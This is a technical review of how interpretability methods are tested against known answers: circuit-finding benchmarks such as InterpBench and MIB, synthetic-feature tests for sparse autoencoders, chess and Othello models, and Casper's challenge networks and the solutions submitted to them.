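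### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output, swaps the value carried by one edge at a time, and removes the edge if the output barely changes. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. One version learns which whole components to keep, and another learns which edges to keep.

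Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating the effect of every swap at once. If an edge carries the value $a_b$ on the base input and $a_s$ on the source, and $L$ measures the network's performance, the estimate is

$$(a_s - a_b) \cdot \nabla_a L$$

Here $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient at the base value. The fifth method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages gradients at several points between the base and the source.

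The table compares ACDC's areas with those of the other methods on the 16 networks. In the last column, 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues report that it also beat the edge version of subnetwork probing, but that advantage is below the usual threshold for a small effect and no larger than ACDC's advantage over EAP-IG, which they treat as a tie. With only 16 networks, a p-value of 0.099 does not show that two methods are equally good.

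The gradients in these networks may be very small because of how the networks respond after being trained until every swap gives the right answer. Between the base value and the source value, the output would stay almost flat, change sharply at some point, and then flatten again. The gradient at the base value would be close to zero, so EAP would miss an edge whose swap changes the answer. EAP-IG could detect the change at an intermediate point, and ACDC performs the swap itself. This would explain the ranking, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it, for instance by stopping the training earlier.

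Later results make the explanation less certain. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran all five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. Plain EAP reached a median area of 0.960, close behind ACDC at 0.979 and EAP-IG at 0.975. Both kinds of subnetwork probing were well behind, at about 0.85. The set of networks was different, so this does not contradict the earlier ranking, but small gradients evidently do not stop EAP from working on many of these networks.

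The ranking also depends on how the researcher draws the curve. These medians use every possible cut-off where a method provides one. When Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes instead, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell below several other methods. The smallest of these sizes, 0.1% of a network's edges, is less than one edge in the median test network, which had 262.

### Adding more circuits

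Each InterpBench network performs one task and probably has too few features to need superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to make the networks more like language models by planting several circuits in one transformer. They designed four small tasks by hand, two of them about brackets, and trained the circuits for several tasks to share MLPs but use separate attention heads. They hoped that sharing an MLP would make its neurons respond to several unrelated things, making the networks useful for testing tools that separate overlapping features. Anders did not have time to check whether this happened.

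The project did improve SIIT. Gupta and colleagues originally swapped one outside component at a time. Anders pointed out that two unused heads could then both duplicate a step of the circuit, and a later MLP could ignore whichever one disagreed, so no single swap would reveal the duplication. The new version swaps each outside component with a probability of 50%, so it often swaps several at once. It also combines the three losses into one weight update instead of three. Gupta and colleagues adopted these changes for the 69 networks they added to InterpBench after their main evaluation. Such duplication might also explain why the frac_prevs network failed when they replaced all its outside components together.

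Tan and colleagues needed more circuits to train a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to recognise circuit edges in transformers it had not seen before. They applied SIIT to 30 further programs from TracrBench, then reloaded each trained network and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Eight passed, 21 failed, and one program did not compile in time. With so few passing, the reliability of such a benchmark depends heavily on checking each network after training.

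They also found that InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. One released network was defective, and 48 others had the same circuits as 8 that they kept. Many InterpBench tasks apply a function such as sine, cube or factorial to each element of a list separately. Such tasks can use the same edges and differ only in what the MLP computes, so they count as one case when testing a method that looks for edges. Several of the 16 networks in the original comparison also treat each word separately, for example by reversing it or checking whether its length is odd. That comparison probably covers fewer than 16 distinct circuits, which makes its p-values weaker evidence.

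After training on 25 networks, the graph neural network reached a median area of 0.946 on the 16 test networks. This fell to 0.926 when Tan and colleagues removed its ability to pass information between edges. But when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit had, a median of 53% of the edges it kept were correct, compared with 71% for ACDC. The graph network also learned from SIIT answer keys, so it may have picked up patterns specific to the Tracr compiler that would not help on an ordinary language model.

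### Scoring circuits when nobody knows the true one

Success on InterpBench shows that a method can find one circuit in a small network that does one task. To compare methods on language models that people actually use, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks, so MIB scores faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when everything outside it takes its values from another input:

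$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer that would be correct for the other input. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model and −4 with everything replaced, a circuit with $m = 2$ has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit with $m = 6$ has a faithfulness of 1.25, which is above 1 because its $m$ is higher than the full model's. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that lower $m$.

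Mueller and colleagues use two scores to deal with this. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method proposes when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards methods that find the parts of the model that help it answer correctly. The circuit–model distance (CMD), for which zero is the best score, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so they must also include the parts that work against the right answer.

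These scores can establish that a small set of components is enough to produce a behaviour on the tested inputs. They cannot establish that the model uses only those components, or that no other circuit would do as well, as with the 85 circuits for XOR. Tan and colleagues calculated CMD on their 16 test networks, where they also knew the true circuits. The table gives the median area over all cut-offs, the median share of the true circuit found by a circuit no larger than it, and the mean CMD:

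| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Share of true circuit found | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

ACDC and EAP-IG did well on both kinds of measure. But the component version of subnetwork probing had a better CMD than plain EAP, even though it recovered much less of the true circuits. Subnetwork probing trains its circuits to preserve behaviour, so a score based on behaviour favours it.

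MIB includes one network with a planted circuit for indirect object identification, where the results conflicted in a similar way. Measuring the exact effect of swapping each edge gave the best CMD of the original methods on GPT-2 small for this task, at 0.02. On the planted circuit, the same method had an area of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time can miss how they act together. But plain EAP, which uses gradients to approximate the same measurement and also treats edges separately, had an area of 0.73, so the second explanation seems insufficient on its own.

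In MIB's original results, EAP-IG was the best method overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of a later public competition, which received eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the data, and improved how it selected edges from their scores. It did especially well on CMD. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and had the strongest CPR results. The paper found no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used. Many results were also missing, possibly because teams lacked the computing power to run their methods on the larger models.

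The winning CPR on GPT-2 small was 2.43 for indirect object identification, up from 1.85 for the main version of EAP-IG. A value this far above 1 means the circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the full model did. Such circuits may help someone improve the model's performance, but they do not accurately describe how it behaves. None of the new methods has a published score on MIB's planted circuit, so the competition provides no direct evidence that they are better at finding true circuits.

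MIB also has a separate track for locating variables, such as whether the model carries a one when it adds two numbers. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, which SIIT also uses during training. One team raised the average accuracy for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% by using non-linear functions to search the model's activations. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions can learn to compute a variable that the model does not represent. A network trained to hold a variable in one known place would help test for this, but InterpBench's keys specify only whole heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues propose extending SIIT to smaller parts of the activations, which would allow that test.

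## Synthetic activations with known features, for testing sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability tools look for the directions that represent individual features, which are finer-grained than whole heads and MLPs. Researchers can test these tools without a network by choosing a set of feature directions, generating artificial activations from them, and checking whether the tool recovers the directions. They most often test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) this way. Researchers use SAEs to break a language model's activations into readable parts and, in some audits, to search for hidden behaviours.

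### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, called latents, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. There are usually many more latents than $x$ has dimensions. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights and the biases $b$ to minimise

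$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $S$ is a penalty on active latents. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly instead. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest across a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every latent below a learned threshold. The average number of active latents per input is known as L0.

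An SAE's loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, not how closely the learned directions match the features. If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, those directions give a short and accurate description, but the wrong directions can also achieve low reconstruction error and high sparsity.

### Generating activations from known features

The designer of a synthetic test picks $N$ directions $d_i$, usually more than the space has dimensions, so that they overlap. For each artificial activation, the designer draws a list of coefficients $c_i$, most of them zero, and computes

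$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i$$

The SAE receives only $x$, and the directions and coefficients serve as the correct answers. The three directions in the earlier example are 120 degrees apart. If their coefficients are 2, 0 and 1, measuring $x$ along each direction gives 1.5, −1.5 and 0. The third feature is active, but measuring along its direction does not detect it.

Overlap is not the only difficulty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE can merge two features even when their directions are at right angles. Suppose $f_1$ represents "dog" and $f_2$ represents "poodle", each with strength 1 when active. In one of their set-ups, 10% of inputs contain $f_1$ alone, 30% contain both and the rest contain neither. The SAE has a single latent, which uses the same direction to encode and decode. If that direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$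 towards $f_2$, the average squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.1\sin^2\theta + 0.3\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ has an error of 0.3, which is 43% of the inputs' average squared length of 0.7. The error is lowest when the latent points about 40 degrees away from $f_1$, where it is 0.046, or about 7%. Training therefore moves the latent away from the true feature.

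A second latent doesn't solve the problem. One latent can point along $f_1$ but fire only for dogs that are not poodles, while the other points along $f_1 + f_2$ and fires for poodles. This pair reconstructs every input perfectly with an average of 0.4 active latents. The correct pair also reconstructs every input perfectly but averages 0.7, because both its latents fire for poodles, so a preference for sparsity favours the wrong pair. Researchers call this fault feature absorption. It depends on the hierarchy, in which $f_2$ never fires without $f_1$. When the two features were only correlated, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with enough latents learned both correctly.

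### Better reconstruction with worse features

The same conflict appears in larger synthetic models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. They also set L0 to 5 and compared a trained SAE with one they had built by hand from the true directions. The trained SAE mixed correlated features, but its squared error was 2.73, against 4.88 for the hand-built one. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the SAE with the correct features would look worse.

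Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but its directions closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

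Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language-model activations while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their latents, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. However, one of the restrictions only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to that starting point. The SAEs held near random values may therefore have learned real features.

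Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed theoretically, in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that when features are very sparse, an SAE can bring an approximate form of the reconstruction loss to zero without recovering any of them. In their own synthetic test, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, about as many as a TopK SAE. That test had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, far fewer features per dimension than the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Researchers who build different synthetic models can evidently reach opposite conclusions about the same SAE design.

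### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, proposed a standard model to make such results comparable. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. On average, the cosine similarity between a direction and the one it overlaps most is about 0.15. The program generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature should be.
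2. Draw a strength for each firing feature from a normal distribution, replacing negative values with zero.
3. Apply the hierarchy, which arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Switch off any feature whose parent is off, allow at most one child of each parent to fire, and scale the child's strength with its parent's.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add them all up, together with a constant vector.

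About 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

The benchmark scores directions and firings separately. For directions, it pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and reports the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

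Here $L$ is the number of latents and $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. For firings, it treats each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. They combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

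which the benchmark averages over all latents.

The faulty pair of latents for dogs and poodles shows why both scores are needed. The first latent has exactly the right direction for "dog", but it fires on only a quarter of the inputs that contain a dog. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. The second latent fires exactly when a poodle is present, but its direction has a similarity of only 0.71 with the poodle feature.

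No design came close to a perfect score. The best F1, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the input by itself. They also had the best MCC, although they reconstructed the input poorly. Simple linear classifiers, trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974. The labels gave them an advantage, but their success shows that the information was in the activations.

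Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that current SAE designs and training methods are at fault, since the data contain only linear features. Their choice of 4,096 latents also contributes, because an SAE with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing features. They consider this part of the problem to solve, since SAEs for language models have the same limitation.

Matching-pursuit SAEs had the opposite profile to Matryoshka SAEs, with the best reconstruction of all the designs but poor MCC and F1. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and every design reconstructed less well except matching pursuit, which reconstructed better but had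 lower MCC and F1. This is probably because more overlap means that more latents happen to fit what is left, whether or not the corresponding features are present. On a language model, researchers could have measured the better reconstruction but not the loss of true features.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers judge its SAEs by indirect metrics. *SAEBench* (2025) is the standard collection. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check whether three of these metrics favour SAEs that have learned the true features:

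- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only $k$ latents. High accuracy suggests that a few latents capture the concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the $N$ latents that matter most for detecting one concept, and checks that this does little damage to the detection of related concepts.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

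Chanin built synthetic versions of these tests and applied them to 35 SAEs: five designs, each at seven levels of L0. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC. A value of 1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Metric | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
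| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing passed, with reservations. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so it barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones. On the same task, its correlation with F1 was −0.22.

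At its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP had no correlation with MCC. The correlation was higher with 500 latents, but higher still (0.71) when the concepts were rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. This suggests that TPP responds partly to feature mixing.

SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting of 10 latents removed, but it scored an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin reports that SCR's correlation at the usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for a precise estimate.

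Tests on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, supported the same conclusion. With 500 latents removed, TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs were trained more. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics and found that the most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

Even this version uses only the encoder, so it misses faults in the decoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that they no longer belonged to the right latents, its score stayed at 0.881. In the same test, SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. RAVEL tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. It would complement sparse probing well, but it needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check it against known features.

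### Board games as a middle course

Synthetic activations don't come from a network that computes anything. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses something closer to a language model: two small transformers, one trained on lists of moves from chess games and the other on lists of moves from Othello games. The transformers never saw a board, but the rules of each game determine the position after every move. A program can therefore label each activation with properties such as "there is a knight on F3", and researchers can treat these properties as the features an SAE ought to find.

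They used two scores. Coverage takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property, and averages over the properties. Board reconstruction uses only latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision, and measures how well they recover the whole position. The table gives the best results for the pieces on each square:

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
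|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifiers trained on the labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores on random weights show that the SAEs were detecting something the networks had learned. But nobody planted these features in the networks. Researchers presume that the networks represent the board because the networks predict legal moves (99.8% of the time in chess) and because linear classifiers can recover the position from their activations. A classifier can succeed, however, even if the network represents the position using different features from those on the researchers' list.

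This did happen to some extent. Latents usually tracked properties relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Such latents would have counted as wrong against a list of properties by colour, so Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from just before White's move. The coverage of 0.48 in chess is hard to interpret for the same reason. The SAE may have missed features of individual squares, or the network may represent common arrangements of several pieces together. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations if they had planted the features themselves.

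### The limit of synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the benchmark's data fit that assumption exactly, so a design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model. This holds only if the benchmark's other settings are no harder than a real model's, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the benchmark's directions overlap more than trillions of features would in a large modern model, so a design that fails because of overlap might do better on such a model.

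Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for an SAE design to work on real networks. Some concepts in real networks may not correspond to single directions. A feature could instead occupy a curved surface in activation space, and an SAE that recovers all 16,384 synthetic directions could still break that feature into many pieces that look unrelated.

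## Networks trained on a known rule whose mechanism is unknown

A designer can also invent a rule, label examples with it, and train a network on them. The answer key then contains the rule but not the mechanism the network learned.

### Casper's two challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT released two networks of this kind and asked other people to recover the rules. He objected that mechanistic interpretability researchers choose the networks and tasks on which they demonstrate their methods, so their successes may owe a lot to that choice. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* calls this "streetlight interpretability". A task set by someone else would be a fairer test. A winning entry had to give the labelling rule as a short program and explain, with evidence, how the network worked.

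One network classified small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Casper chose a hidden image and labeled each digit by its distance from it, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images very close to the hidden one or very far from it were labeled 1, and those in between were labeled 0. The network labeled about 96% of test images correctly.

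The other network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112. Casper's formula for its labels keeps a running score, z, which starts at 0:

| Step | Condition | Change to z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$ | Add 3 |
| 2 | $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$ | Subtract 2 |
| 3 | Always | Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result |
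| 4 | $y < 133 - x$ and z is now below −3 | Add 5.5 |

The label is 1 if z ends at 0 or above. For x = 4 and y = 9, the steps give 3 − 2 − 5 + 5.5 = 1.5, so the label is 1. For x = 9 and y = 9, they give 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the label is 0. The result of step 3 changes erratically from one value of x to the next, so the labels form irregular stripes when plotted as a grid.

### Detectors for a hidden image

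Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges together, spending about 24 working hours on each and a few more days on testing and writing up.

For the image network, they plotted the activations of the 200 neurons in the second-to-last layer along the two directions of greatest variation. The images formed a V, with those that the network labelled 0 near the corner. For each neuron, they then generated an input that activated it strongly. Many of these inputs looked like a handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. An image of a 1 that Casper had published as a hint lay at the far end of one arm of the V, and its negative matched the direction of the other arm.

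They concluded that 48 neurons detect inputs that resemble the hidden image, 31 detect inputs that resemble its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. The network outputs 1 if either group responds strongly enough, and 0 otherwise.

Their version of the labelling rule does not look like Casper's. It multiplies each pixel of the input by the corresponding pixel of the hidden image minus ½, adds up the products, and assigns 0 if the total falls between two thresholds. But if $x_i$ and $c_i$ are the pixels of the input and the hidden image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every $c_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, then

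$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right)$$

A threshold on the distance is then also a threshold on their total. Grey pixels in the hidden image make the two rules differ slightly. Casper accepted the answer, though a grader comparing the two programs line by line would have rejected it.

To test the mechanism, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set the detectors to zero, which pushed almost every image into class 1. Zero was not a neutral value, because the detectors for the negative are below zero when they detect nothing. The researchers then used each neuron's minimum over the dataset instead. With this change, disabling one group of detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images that resembled that group's target and hardly affected it on images that resembled the other group's target.

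### Causal scrubbing

The most demanding test was causal scrubbing, which checks a whole explanation at once. Any explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given component. The tester therefore replaces each component's activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those the explanation treats as equivalent for that component. The tester does this for all the components together and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains.

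When an input image resembles the hidden one, the test replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on another image. For detectors of the hidden image, the other image must resemble the hidden one about as closely as the input does. For detectors of the negative, it can be any image that does not resemble the negative, and for the 121 idle neurons it can be any image. These replacements left 93–94% of the network's labels unchanged, so the explanation is wrong or incomplete for roughly 6% of the network's behaviour.

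A score like this means little unless we also know how much the tester could scramble under the explanation. An explanation claiming that every difference between inputs matters to every neuron would allow no replacements, so it would score 100%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation allowed a great deal of scrambling, since they could completely randomise more than half the neurons.

Casper considers the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but regrets publishing the hint, because it allowed one person to find the labelling rule by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs, without any mechanistic work. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, though the image helped them recognise what the two arms of the V represented.

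### A formula that could not be read from the weights

The number-pair network labelled 98.6% of all 12,769 pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced each attention head's pattern with its average, so that the heads behaved the same way on every input, and 92.9% of the network's answers stayed the same. With attention fixed, the residual stream after the attention layer is a vector that depends on x plus a vector that depends on y. Only two directions in this space mattered much. In effect, the network answered 1 when

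$$f_1(x) + g_1(y) > t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad f_2(x) + g_2(y) > t_2$$

Here $f_1$, $g_1$, $f_2$ and $g_2$ are lists with one number for each possible input, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are thresholds. The MLP did little more than compute the "and". The four lists reproduced the full network's answers on 91.5% of pairs. Under causal scrubbing, the network's accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 94.1%.

The solvers did not find Casper's formula in these lists. They argued that the network had memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the rest from nearby pairs, so nobody could recover the formula from its weights. This is plausible because the condition $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$ is the same as $x^4/40{,}000 < y$, which a list with one number for each x can encode without any powers or roots. Many other formulas would fit the same list.

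Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He could have withheld the prize because he had asked for the formula, but he thought the explanation was thorough and left little room for improvement. He still wanted to know why the network learned the irregular stripes well, yet its mistakes cluster where the boundary between the two labels is curved.

The dispute over the asterisk comes from Casper's answer key, which contained the rule he had used to label the data. The challenge rested on the assumption that a good enough account of the network would lead back to that rule, but here it led to four lists of numbers. Casper's formula doesn't describe what the network does on the 1.4% of pairs, about 180, that the network got wrong.

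### Interpolation or an algorithm

Casper concludes that the network interpolates, labelling each point according to its neighbours. The alternative is program induction, in which training finds a compact procedure like the one that generated the labels. He thinks well-chosen toy tasks have encouraged researchers to believe that networks generally do program induction. If they mostly interpolate, the search for tidy algorithms inside them will often fail. Interpolation would also weaken the hope of learning about the world by studying a trained network, because a good account of this network did not reveal the rule behind its data.

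That conclusion may not generalize beyond this one network, because how a network learns a rule probably depends on the rule. Casper deliberately chose an arbitrary formula, so there was no elegant regularity for the network to learn. Transformers trained on modular addition did find a compact method, as did most of the small networks trained on algorithmic tasks that Huang and colleagues tried to decompile.

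A later solver, who treated each value of x as a row of labels, disputed the conclusion even for this network. Every row in Casper's grid is all 0, all 1, or switches between them once or twice, which makes six patterns. The solver argued that the network builds these patterns from a few simple moves, such as pushing the right-hand part of a row towards 0. With the other neurons and the rest of the residual stream removed, four of the 1,024 MLP neurons, each making one such move, matched the network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. Attention also seemed to matter more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. Averaging every head except one preserved 97.1% of the answers, compared with 92.9% when they averaged all of them.

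The later solver suggested that the network may use a coherent algorithm for the patterns and interpolate only to place the switches. In that case, Casper's two possibilities would be compatible. The evidence has gaps because the solver chose the four neurons deliberately and had not independently tested the proposed mechanism. The answer key does not help decide between the two accounts, since both are about the network's mechanism, which Casper did not design.

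Casper and one of his readers also disagreed about whether toy problems are worth setting. Casper wrote that future challenges should not be toys, and his next competition used trojans in a large image classifier. The reader replied that more people can work on toy problems, which need fewer resources to iterate on and isolate one part of a difficulty at a time. The reader also argued that immature methods need somewhere to develop before they justify large resources, and that researchers can discard the ones that fail to scale. Casper answered that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

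The reader's case is stronger for toys that nobody chose for being solvable. Casper's own challenges were toys, yet they produced a result that surprised many researchers in the field. Small networks trained on a known task also make good exercises for learners. The monthly problems from the training programme ARENA are one example, and they inspired the Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*.

### Several mechanisms for one function

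As with XOR, networks can perform modular addition in more than one way. Researchers have found two methods in trained networks, called the clock and the pizza. Both place the numbers around a circle, giving each number $a$ an angle $\theta_a$.

The clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees, which add up to 120 degrees, the position of 4. A network can add angles by multiplying coordinates, since $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$.

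The pizza averages the two points instead. Adding their coordinates gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The midpoint of 1 and 3 therefore lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on a clock face, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The network has to treat both directions as meaning 4. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction. A network can handle such pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

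Both methods give the right sums, so a solver who described a pizza network as adding angles would predict its answers correctly but be wrong about how it computes them. Based on the formula, the solver could find the mistake by checking whether the signal on a single circle weakens when the two numbers are nearly opposite. It does in a pizza network, but in a clock network the signal does not depend on how far apart the numbers are.

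Compiled networks allow a stricter comparison. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) used the Tracr compiler to build two transformers that detect an *a* followed immediately by a *b*. One looks up the previous token and then applies the whole rule. The other also separately computes whether the previous token is *a* and whether the current one is *b*. Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters.

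Lžičař then looked at four intermediate steps in these programs. Each step uses two known directions in the residual stream, and removing them changes 17.3% of the outputs. He tested how well different pairs of directions could account for these changes on sequences held out from the fit, where an error of 0 is perfect. The correct pairs had errors of almost 0, and the pairs belonging to other named variables had errors of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs at each step had an error between 0.009 and 0.058. At the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. An intervention may therefore distinguish two mechanisms at one place in a network but not at another. The procedure also used the compiler's records to define the effect to be explained, so it can't find an unknown mechanism by itself.

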